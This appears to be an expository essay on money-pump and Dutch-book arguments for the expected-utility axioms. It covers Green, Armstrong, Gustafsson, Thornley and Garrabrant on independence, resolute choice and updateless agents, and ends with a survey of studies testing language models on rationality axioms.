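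An agent that starts with a fixed sum is safe from exploitation exactly when its preferences are quasi-convex, meaning that no mixture ranks above both of its parts. Otherwise, a cash version of the coin-flip pump can exploit it. Suppose a mixture is worth $100 to the agent and its parts are worth $90 and $80. The agent will swap $100 for the mixture and, once the first stage has settled which part it gets, swap that part for $90 or $80.

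Now suppose that the preferences are quasi-convex and the agent swaps $100 for a staged lottery. At least one branch must be worth $100 or more, since otherwise the lottery would rank above all its branches. The agent never accepts a worse replacement for that branch, so the same reasoning applies at the next stage, and the next. At the end, some branch is still at least as good as $100 for sure. The outsider therefore can't leave the agent with less than $100 on every branch. (Continuity and dominance rule out the remaining possibility, that one branch pays exactly $100 while others pay less.)

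Quasi-convexity is much weaker than independence. It prevents a mixture from ranking above both its parts but, unlike betweenness, lets it rank below both. It also doesn't require homotheticity. Weighted-utility and disappointment-averse agents satisfy it, as do risk-averse agents with rank-dependent preferences. Cautious expected utility describes agents who like mixtures, so unless they also satisfy betweenness, there is some fixed sum from which they can lose.

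An agent can therefore make Allais's choices without being exposed to this kind of loss from a fixed sum. The mixing-averse agent and Gul's disappointment-averse agent both make those choices and are quasi-convex. Green concludes that exploitation is a strong argument for quasi-convexity but "only a qualified bolstering of the argument for linearity", the property that independence adds. To use the exploitation argument against a quasi-convex agent, we would need reason to think that the agent holds one of the lotteries that make it vulnerable.

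### Strong and weak pumps

Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, seems to reach a more sweeping conclusion, that an agent is vulnerable only to the extent that it deviates from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He distinguishes two kinds of pump:

- A strong pump returns both sides to exactly the situation they started in, apart from the payments, without any lottery having been settled along the way.
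- A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, apart from the payments, but some lotteries may have been settled in the meantime.

Armstrong argues that, given completeness, transitivity protects an agent against strong pumps, and that a transitive agent is safe from weak pumps if and only if it satisfies independence. In his proof, an agent holds a lottery that gives B with probability p and D otherwise. It prefers a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, although it likes A no better than B and C no better than D. It pays to switch lotteries, then after the draw it swaps A back for B, or C back for D. According to an addendum, this pump doesn't require continuity.

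The result agrees with Green's theorem for uncertain wealth. Armstrong's agent already owns the lottery that makes it vulnerable, but Green also considers the case where the exploiter has to supply the risk. To use the plan-reversal pump on a weighted-utility agent that starts with a fixed sum, the exploiter must first persuade it to take a suitable lottery, and Green's theorem shows that no sequence of such trades can leave the agent with a dominated result.

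Armstrong also suggests that an exploiter can use a weak pump only once for each lottery the agent happens to hold. This isn't true of the mixing-seeking agent. Its preferences are transitive, so no strong pump works on it, but the coin-flip pump leaves the agent with a version of its starting prize, so the exploiter can immediately run it again. The pump counts as weak because the exploiter's coin lands during it.

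Armstrong adds that an agent that violates independence can foresee the pump and adjust its choices. In the plan-reversal pump, an agent with foresight would notice that it was going to switch back and refuse to pay for the first switch.

### Dutch books against rank-dependent agents

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In most accounts, a bookmaker offers the bets. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, remove the bookmaker and define a book as a set of preferences that the agent holds at the same time, where the preferred options have a lower total payoff than the rejected options in every state of the world.

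One example is a gambler who would rather bet $1 on any single number on a roulette wheel than not bet. A winning bet makes a profit of $35. The wheel has 37 numbers, so betting $1 on every number loses $1 overall, wherever the ball lands.

Suppose an agent has complete and transitive preferences over gambles and a fair price for each. Diecidue and Wakker prove that no Dutch book can be made against the agent if and only if it maximizes expected payoff under some assignment of probabilities. Maximizing expected payoff is a stronger condition than maximizing expected utility, so the theorem supports expected utility only if we measure payoffs in units of utility instead of dollars.

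Preferences can form a book without violating expected utility or making a person exploitable. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their money. They prefer $9 for sure to a bet that pays $20 if a coin lands heads, and also to a bet that pays $20 if the same toss lands tails. These preferences form a book because the two sure sums add up to $18, while the two bets together pay $20. But nobody can use these preferences to take the $2 difference. If the person already holds both bets, they have $20 for sure and will refuse to swap either bet for $9.

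A Dutch book therefore causes a real loss only if the agent ignores what it already holds. Diecidue and Wakker call this necessary condition additivity, meaning that receiving something extra never changes a preference. They consider it reasonable for moderate stakes, but it is a strong assumption for agents whose preferences depend on the whole lottery.

Both the mixing-averse and the mixing-seeking agent have rank-dependent preferences. If we extend their formulas to payoffs of any size in utility units, a book can be made against either agent. The mixing-averse agent values a bet that pays one unit on heads at 0.25, and the same bet on tails at 0.25, so it prefers a sure 0.3 to each bet. It ends up with 0.6, when the two bets together would have guaranteed 1. The mixing-seeking agent values each bet at 0.707, so it prefers each bet to a sure 0.7 and ends up with 1 instead of 1.4. Books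 therefore don't distinguish the two agents, although only the mixing-seeking agent can lose from a sure start in Green's process.

In both cases, the two bets hedge each other, since one pays when the other doesn't. Diecidue and Wakker prove that if we consider only gambles that rank the states in the same order, which rules out hedging, then no book can be made against an agent exactly when it maximizes a rank-dependent version of expected payoff. They regard the theory mainly as a description of how people choose, and don't conclude that rank-dependent preferences are rational. They also present a book as an internal inconsistency rather than a way to ruin someone.

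### A pump for agents with foresight

*On The Independence Axiom* states that sophisticated choosers, who plan around their own later choices, are immune to money pumps. But Gustafsson has a pump that works on them, in which the agent pays to prevent a swap that it knows it would otherwise make.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. The agent starts with the mixture of B and C.

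1. The exploiter offers to leave the mixture as it is, with no further offers, in return for a small fee.
2. If the agent refuses, the draw takes place. If the result is C, nothing more happens. If it is B, the exploiter offers to swap B for A.

The agent prefers A to B, so it knows it would accept the swap from B to A. If it refuses to pay the small fee, it will therefore end up with the mixture of A and C, which it likes less than the mixture of B and C minus the fee. So it pays, even though it could have kept the original mixture of B and C for free by turning down both offers.

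All three example agents fall for this, with the same charges as before:

| | Weighted-utility | Mixing-averse | Mixing-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting lottery | 25% chance of going on to a 74% chance of the best prize | 50% chance of the best prize, otherwise a 70% chance of it | 50% chance of the best prize, otherwise the middle prize |
| Its score | 0.102 | 0.723 | 0.854 |
| Swap the agent foresees | The gamble for the sure middle prize | The gamble for the sure middle prize | The middle prize for a 30% chance of the best |
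| Score if it refuses to pay | 0.086 | 0.625 | 0.806 |
| Charge for preventing the swap | First chance falls from 25% to 22% | First chance falls from 50% to 45% | First chance falls from 50% to 45% |
| Score if it pays | 0.089 | 0.697 | 0.835 |

As in the plan-reversal pump, the agent has to start with the right kind of lottery.

The Allais choices need a separate pump, because someone can make them without having any preference between the two reduced options. Gustafsson adapts one from Howard Raiffa. The agent holds a coin flip that gives L3 on heads and L2 on tails. It would pay two small fees to swap L3 for L4 after heads, or L2 for L1 after tails. But a coin flip between L4 and L1 gives the same chances as one between L3 and L2, which are 45% for nothing, 50% for a million and 5% for 5 million. An agent with foresight sees that it will pay two fees for the chances it already has. It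 therefore accepts an offer to pay one fee now and receive no more offers, even though it could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

### Every premise in the argument

The pump for independence shows that an agent is irrational only if we accept several premises. In plain words, Gustafsson's are

- Separability: the agent's past, and the outcomes chance has already ruled out, make no difference to which choices are rational now.
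- Foresight: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account. It needs to trust its future rationality only at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- Small fees: whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another, it would still prefer it after paying some small enough fee.
- Unexploitability: a rational agent that knows the whole series of offers doesn't pay for something it could have kept by refusing them all.
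- Possibility: an agent could actually face this series of offers.
- Invulnerability: if certain preferences force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The argument also relies on reduction, because it compares whole plans as if they were one-stage lotteries.

The foresight premise assumes only that an agent that has chosen rationally so far will continue to do so. Many arguments about foresight also assume that an agent will choose rationally even after an irrational choice, which critics find hard to justify. Suppose that refusing the fee were rational. The agent would then still be rational when the exploiter offered the swap, so it would accept. But this would leave it with the mixture it likes less, so refusing the fee is not rational.

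These premises cover only strict reversals, where the agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A. The one-directional axiom also rules out preferring A to B while considering the mixtures equally good. Gustafsson (2020) shows why this gap matters in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, using an invented theory with good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes. A lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. An agent following this theory prefers a good outcome to a neutral one but is indifferent once each is mixed half-and-half with a cancelling outcome. The agent violates independence but never reverses a strict preference, so the pump doesn't work.

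Gustafsson therefore adds completeness, transitivity and a form of dominance. Dominance implies that making A slightly worse also makes its mixture slightly worse, which turns the tie between mixtures into a strict reversal. To reach the biconditional version of independence, he also assumes that paying a fee always makes a lottery worse. For the Allais choices, he needs only the original premises and a weak form of dominance.

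*There are no coherence theorems* points out that conclusions reached in this way are not theorems. We can prove the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without deciding what is rational, but a money-pump argument needs premises like these, some of which may be false.

### Paying to avoid information

Foresight can also lead an agent to pay to avoid learning something. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) extends the argument to agents who care whether probabilities are known.

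Suppose an agent would rather bet on a fair coin than on a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. It prefers betting on heads to betting on red, and betting on tails to betting on black. Now suppose it can find out whether the results match, meaning heads and red or tails and black.

If the coin and the color match (heads with red, or tails with black), a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on red does, so the agent should be indifferent between them. The same holds for tails and black. If they don't match, heads wins exactly when black does, and tails wins exactly when red does, so heads is better than red only if black is better than tails. Whether the agent learns that they match or that they don't, it will therefore no longer prefer the coin in at least one of the two pairs.

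Suppose the pair is the bet on heads and the bet on red, and the agent holds the bet on heads with a small fee already attached. It knows that, whichever answer it hears, it would then swap this bet for the one on red. Before hearing the answer, it prefers the bet on heads even with a second fee, so it pays that fee to avoid hearing the answer and being offered the swap. It could have kept its bet without paying the second fee by hearing the answer and refusing the swap.

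This argument assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences before and after it hears the answer, and that it ignores possibilities that the answer rules out. It doesn't assume any particular theory of ambiguity. Elga and Gustafsson report that Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in 2009 that naive ambiguity-averse agents sometimes choose dominated plans but sophisticated ones avoid this. The new pump works on sophisticated agents, and a variant works on naive ones.

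### The other axioms

Exploiting cyclic preferences also requires a different money pump if the agent has foresight. The academic who paid the dean for three swaps could have predicted the last swap and stopped earlier. In Gustafsson's version, the academic holds contract A, and the dean offers to let them keep it for a small fee. If they refuse, he will offer B for A, and if they refuse that, he will offer C for A. The academic would accept C at the end because they prefer it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave them with C, so they would accept B, which they prefer. This means that refusing to pay the fee would leave them with B. They prefer A with the fee to B, so they pay at the start to keep a contract they already had.

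An agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited, but won't necessarily be. If it has no view on how A compares with B, it may swap A for B, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A that it also can't compare with B. Each swap is permissible, so we need a further premise to conclude that the agent acted irrationally.

An exploiter can get arbitrarily close to money-pumping an agent who violates continuity, but can't fully do it. Someone who would accept no risk of death for an extra candy bar will pay a fixed amount to remove any risk of death, however tiny. The exploiter collects the full fee and almost always gives up nothing in return, but this isn't a true pump because the person does get the risk removed.

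An agent that violates only reduction can lose in one trade. The disappointment-averse agent of this kind prefers a one-stage lottery with a 20% chance of $4,000 to a two-stage lottery with the same overall chance, so it will pay to have the stages combined. This payment is a loss only if the final probabilities are all that matter, which the agent denies.

| Violation | How an exploiter profits | What the argument needs |
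|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Sells the agent worse chances in one trade | The agent trades according to its preferences |
| Reduction | Charges for combining the stages of a lottery | Only final probabilities count |
| Transitivity (cyclic preferences) | Charges at the start for letting the agent keep what it has | Gustafsson's six premises |
| Completeness | Offers two swaps that the agent may accept | Permissible swaps can add up to irrational behaviour |
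| Continuity | Charges a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small change in risk | The other axioms, and a rule against paying such fees |
| Quasi-convexity (the agent likes some mixtures better than both parts) | Sells a coin flip, then trades again once the coin lands | Separability, reduction and no foresight |
| Independence, for an agent without foresight | Charges for changing a plan and for changing back | Separability, reduction and a suitable starting lottery |
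| Independence, for an agent with foresight | Charges for preventing a later swap | Gustafsson's six premises, reduction and a suitable starting lottery; completeness, transitivity and dominance to cover every violation |
| Independence, in Allais's choices | Charges one fee to spare the agent two | Gustafsson's six premises, reduction, weak dominance and a suitable starting lottery |
| Independence, through ambiguity aversion | Charges for avoiding information | Completeness, transitivity, foresight, small fees and ignoring what the information rules out |

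## Whether an agent that can avoid exploitation must still satisfy independence

Every pump against independence described so far needs separability, the premise that a choice depends only on what can still happen. Edward McClennen argued in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* that an agent can reject this premise, and *On The Independence Axiom* builds on his argument. Separability and dynamic consistency together imply independence, but dynamic consistency is what protects an agent from being pumped, because an agent that always carries out its plans can't be persuaded to abandon them halfway. If so, an agent can avoid exploitation either by satisfying independence or by keeping to its plans.

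### Keeping to the plan

Take the weighted-utility agent from the previous section, which has a 25% chance of surviving a draw and going on to a gamble. It can pay a fee to prevent a later offer to swap the gamble for the middle prize, so it has three plans:

- refuse to pay the fee, then keep the gamble (score 0.102)
- pay the fee (0.089)
- refuse to pay the fee, then accept the swap (0.086).

A sophisticated chooser pays, but a resolute chooser picks the first plan, turns down both offers and loses nothing. The resolute chooser also avoids the money pump for Allais's choices, because it never adopts the plan of paying both fees.

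Any agent that knows every offer in advance, ranks whole plans by a rule that respects dominance, and carries out the best one has this protection, whether or not it satisfies independence. Refusing everything is one of its plans, so it can't end up with a plan that refusing everything dominates. In the follow-up essay on the dimensions of decision theory, Kendiukhov gives a version of this argument for finite decision trees and warns that it fails when offers come as a surprise. Gustafsson wouldn't count a loss from surprise offers as a money pump, but the exploiter would still make a profit.

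### Gustafsson's dilemma

After the draw, the weighted-utility agent seems to prefer the middle prize, which scores 0.6, to the gamble, which scores 0.587. Gustafsson argues that if the agent keeps the gamble anyway, it is either acting against its preference or has changed its preference, and that neither helps defend its original preferences.

If the agent acts against its preference, it chooses what it likes less, all things considered. Some defenders of resolute choice reply that the plan still serves the agent's ends, because following it is better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason before the draw, but once the agent has survived the draw, the alternative to following the plan is the middle prize, which the agent prefers.

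If the agent has changed its preferences, it has avoided exploitation only by giving up the ones in dispute. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He adds that adopting a plan in a way that changes the agent's preferences is an extra option, which the original decision problem didn't include. So is making the agent unable to deviate from the plan. Sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast was a different option for Odysseus from sailing past them untied. An exploiter could attach a large enough penalty to the extra option that it isn't worth taking.

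The agent could also say that it cares about keeping its plans, so that "the middle prize after breaking a plan" is a different outcome from the middle prize alone. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since the agent's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply. He responds similarly to an agent that hates being money-pumped. By the time it can act on that feeling, it can no longer keep its original option for free, so it is worrying about a sunk cost. He admits that this restricts what an agent may reasonably care about, and a purely formal theory of choice would contain no such restriction.

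### Preferences about whole plans

In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, Kendiukhov answers that the resolute agent has preferences over whole plans and ranks them the same way before and after the draw, so it never had the preference it supposedly overrides. The scores of 0.6 and 0.587 apply only when the whole decision is between those two options.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, because the agent has one ranking and acts on it throughout. But Gustafsson can still object to the ranking itself. The agent takes the middle prize if someone simply offers it the two options, but takes the gamble if it had to survive a draw first, even though the possible outcomes from then on are the same. One commenter objects that the agent passes up something that would satisfy its preferences better. That is true only if its preferences should be about what can still happen, which the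 resolute agent denies. Money pumps can't settle this disagreement, because separability is one of their premises.

Another commenter raises a more practical objection, that resolute choice requires a moment at which the agent fixes its plan. In an example with a single draw, that moment is obvious. But an agent facing the "immediate" choice has already survived many earlier risks. If its plan goes back far enough to include them, it may prefer the gamble, but if its plan starts now, it takes the middle prize. The theory therefore can't predict the agent's choice until someone specifies when its plans begin. An expected-utility maximizer doesn't have this problem, because possibilities that chance has ruled out contribute the same amount to both options and cancel.

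### Possibilities that did not happen

Scott Garrabrant, who described the couple that would rather toss a coin, makes a related claim in a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes. He says that every argument for expected utility he knows of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it learns that it isn't in them. He prefers "updateless" agents, which choose a policy for what to do after each possible observation and evaluate it as if they hadn't yet observed anything. Unlike a resolute agent, an updateless agent needn't have made a plan in advance, because it does what it would have planned.

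In the usual example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $250, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails and considers only what can still happen will refuse. An updateless agent that cares about its average payoff will hand over the $100, because the policy of paying is worth ½ × $250 − ½ × $100 = $75.

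This agent violates separability, but these choices don't violate independence. The agent would rather keep $100 than lose it, yet it prefers the coin flip in which it loses $100 on tails. Independence would rule this out only if the two coin flips shared a third lottery on heads, but the agent gets $250 on heads under one policy and nothing under the other. Over whole policies, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

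Several readers objected that an updateless agent's preferences over policies could satisfy independence, and Kendiukhov accepts this in *Ihor Kendiukhov comments on On The Independence Axiom*. The violations would then appear only when the agent's choices are evaluated one branch at a time. Kendiukhov replies that economists and financial advisers do evaluate choices this way when they apply the theory.

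Garrabrant holds that an updateless agent may satisfy independence but has no reason to. It could rank policies by any rule that gives a complete order. For example, a rank-dependent agent that squares the chance of doing better values the policy of paying at −$100 + ¼ × $350 = −$12.50, so it refuses to pay, but it is just as updateless as the agent that pays. Another contributor points out that a fully updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so it has no second decision to be consistent with. To test such an agent for independence, we would have to know what it would have chosen from a different set of policies.

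Kendiukhov's follow-up essay concludes more broadly that whether an agent's rule for scoring lotteries is coherent depends on which lottery the agent associates with each action and how its earlier and later choices fit together. For instance, an agent that violates independence and reconsiders after each piece of news may pay to avoid free information. If the same agent commits to a policy beforehand, information can only add to its options, because it can always plan to ignore it.

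Kendiukhov hoped to find combinations that are coherent without qualification, but found only conditional results. A combination that prevents one kind of failure can still allow another. The essay cites a 2025 paper by Richard Pettigrew, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek, which shows that some risk-weighted rules can recommend against their own use when an agent chooses which decision rule to follow. Being resolute within a decision tree doesn't prevent this.

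### Are there any coherence theorems?

Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* splits the usual argument into two steps. First, anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility violates an axiom. Second, anyone who violates an axiom is disposed to make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than they could have been. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" that supposedly establish both steps, and infer that advanced artificial agents will maximize expected utility because they won't make such choices.

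The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem prove only the first step and are not about exploitation. Dutch-book arguments for the laws of probability concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments address the second step, but they aren't theorems.

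Thornley's main target is the money pump for completeness, which relies on two permissible swaps. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to either. (If it were indifferent, it would prefer whichever option came with the extra dollar.) It swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone.

The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its own choices. The rule could do so only if every option still available were worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent with foresight would have taken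 the better option earlier.

Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He agrees that the rule doesn't require acting against a preference, but can't see what would be irrational about deviating. The agent had ruled out the egg alone because the egg with a dollar was available, and the egg with a dollar no longer is. This is a good reply to the claim that rationality requires the rule. It is a weaker reply to Thornley, who asks what advanced artificial agents will do, because an agent can follow the rule whether or not rationality requires it.

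The better the rule protects the agent, the less the agent's incomplete preferences show in its choices. Both depend on how long the agent remembers what it has turned down. If its memory resets each day, an exploiter can give it the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar on Monday, then swap the egg alone for the album on Tuesday and keep the dollar. If the agent never forgets, it will refuse the egg on Tuesday too, and its choices will fit a complete ranking with the album on top.

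Thornley also suggests that if the pump for completeness fails, the pumps for the other axioms fail too, since Gustafsson's defence of them relies on completeness. This goes too far for independence, because Gustafsson's pumps for strict reversals and for Allais's choices don't depend on completeness. To escape these pumps, an agent has to give up one of the other premises, such as separability.

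Other people expect competition to favour agents that satisfy independence, whether or not rationality requires it. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* asks whether such agents would gain control of more resources in a market of different AI systems. According to the replies, the answer depends on how we measure success. If we compare average resources, agents that maximize average resources will do well almost by definition, and a different measure will favour agents that maximize something else.

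### What an observer learns when a pump fails

Suppose we try the pump from the start of this section on three agents. Two are the sophisticated and resolute versions of the weighted-utility agent. The third maximizes expected utility, with utilities of 0 for the worst prize, 0.7 for the middle prize and 1 for the best.

| | Fee to prevent the swap | Swap after the draw | Middle prize or gamble, with no draw |
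|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated violator | Pays | Would accept | Middle prize |
| Resolute violator | Refuses | Refuses | Middle prize |
| Expected-utility maximizer | Refuses | Refuses | Gamble |

The resolute violator and the expected-utility maximizer respond to the pump in the same way. We can tell them apart only by asking what they would choose if there were no draw, and that question doesn't test whether they can be exploited. An agent that nobody can exploit may therefore satisfy independence, or it may violate independence and keep to its plans. Such an agent may also violate completeness, since an agent with Thornley's rule also turns down the last swap.

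This weakens the inference from "advanced agents won't be exploitable" to "advanced agents will maximize expected utility". Training or competition could remove every exploitable pattern of behaviour by making an agent resolute. Garrabrant thinks that systems that can inspect and modify themselves might well become updateless, for much the same reasons that others expect them to acquire a utility function.

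### Axiom tests on language models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Some questions set a clear goal, while others left the goal to the model. Each model's score was the proportion of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that reasoned in writing before answering scored consistently higher than those that didn't. Steering a model towards an emotion such as fear lowered its score modestly, and stronger steering lowered it more.

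Part of the improvement may be better arithmetic. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B began choosing a gamble over a sure sum almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger. Any agent that always picks the largest average payoff satisfies all four axioms, whether or not it has stable preferences about anything else. The same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to a bet with unknown odds. This needn't violate expected utility, because a model that expected the unknown odds to be poor would make the same choice. To rule that out, we would have to offer it both a bet that the uncertain event happens and a bet that it doesn't.

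More studies have tested transitivity, with mixed results:

- *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models on gambles against two statistical versions of transitivity. Only the chat and instruct models showed failures, and only one of them, Llama 3 8B Instruct, failed both versions. The base models, which had no such fine-tuning, passed.
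- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to seven models' pairwise choices in four domains, such as countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of choices that the researchers had held back, and transitivity checks passed. But the study's title describes a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour.
- *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models moral dilemmas in 12 sets, which varied the severity of the case and the order of the options. In 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices, a single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's usual choices. In only 8 did the model follow a ranking at least nine times out of ten. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

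The independence axiom for lotteries is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns whether adding an option changes the choice between the others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested the second of these. It scored open and frontier models on six conditions and found that independence of irrelevant alternatives was the weakest for the whole group, while most models scored almost perfectly on completeness. A model can fail that test without violating the independence axiom for lotteries.

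Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using representation theorems for finite data, including Afriat's, to test and train models. The tests use only the model's own choices, so humans don't have to supply correct answers. Andrews reports a 2023 study by Chen and others in which GPT-3.5's efficiency scores averaged above 0.997 in each of four domains. Each test involved only two goods, though, so it couldn't have distinguished a failure of completeness from a failure of transitivity. Andrews also recommends testing a model in one role at a time, because there is no obvious reason why its answers as a weather forecaster should be consistent with its answers as an investor. An observer who pools answers from different roles may find violations that don't occur within any one role. A model that passes every test may still have terrible goals, because the axioms don't specify what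 its goals should be.

A failed test doesn't identify which axiom a person or a language model has violated. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its method to language models, illustrates this with Allais's choices. The philosopher Isaac Levi explained those choices in 1986 by letting an agent have indeterminate probabilities and utilities, so that it can't compare every pair of options. On his account, the agent violates ordering but not independence. For both people and models, this explanation works only if at least one of the choices didn't express a strict preference.

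Models can sometimes be exploited. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chadwick and others that built Dutch books from models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences. One-off questions can't show whether a model that violates independence is exploitable. An experimenter would have to offer it the same gamble before a draw, after the draw and with no draw, and see whether it keeps to its plan.
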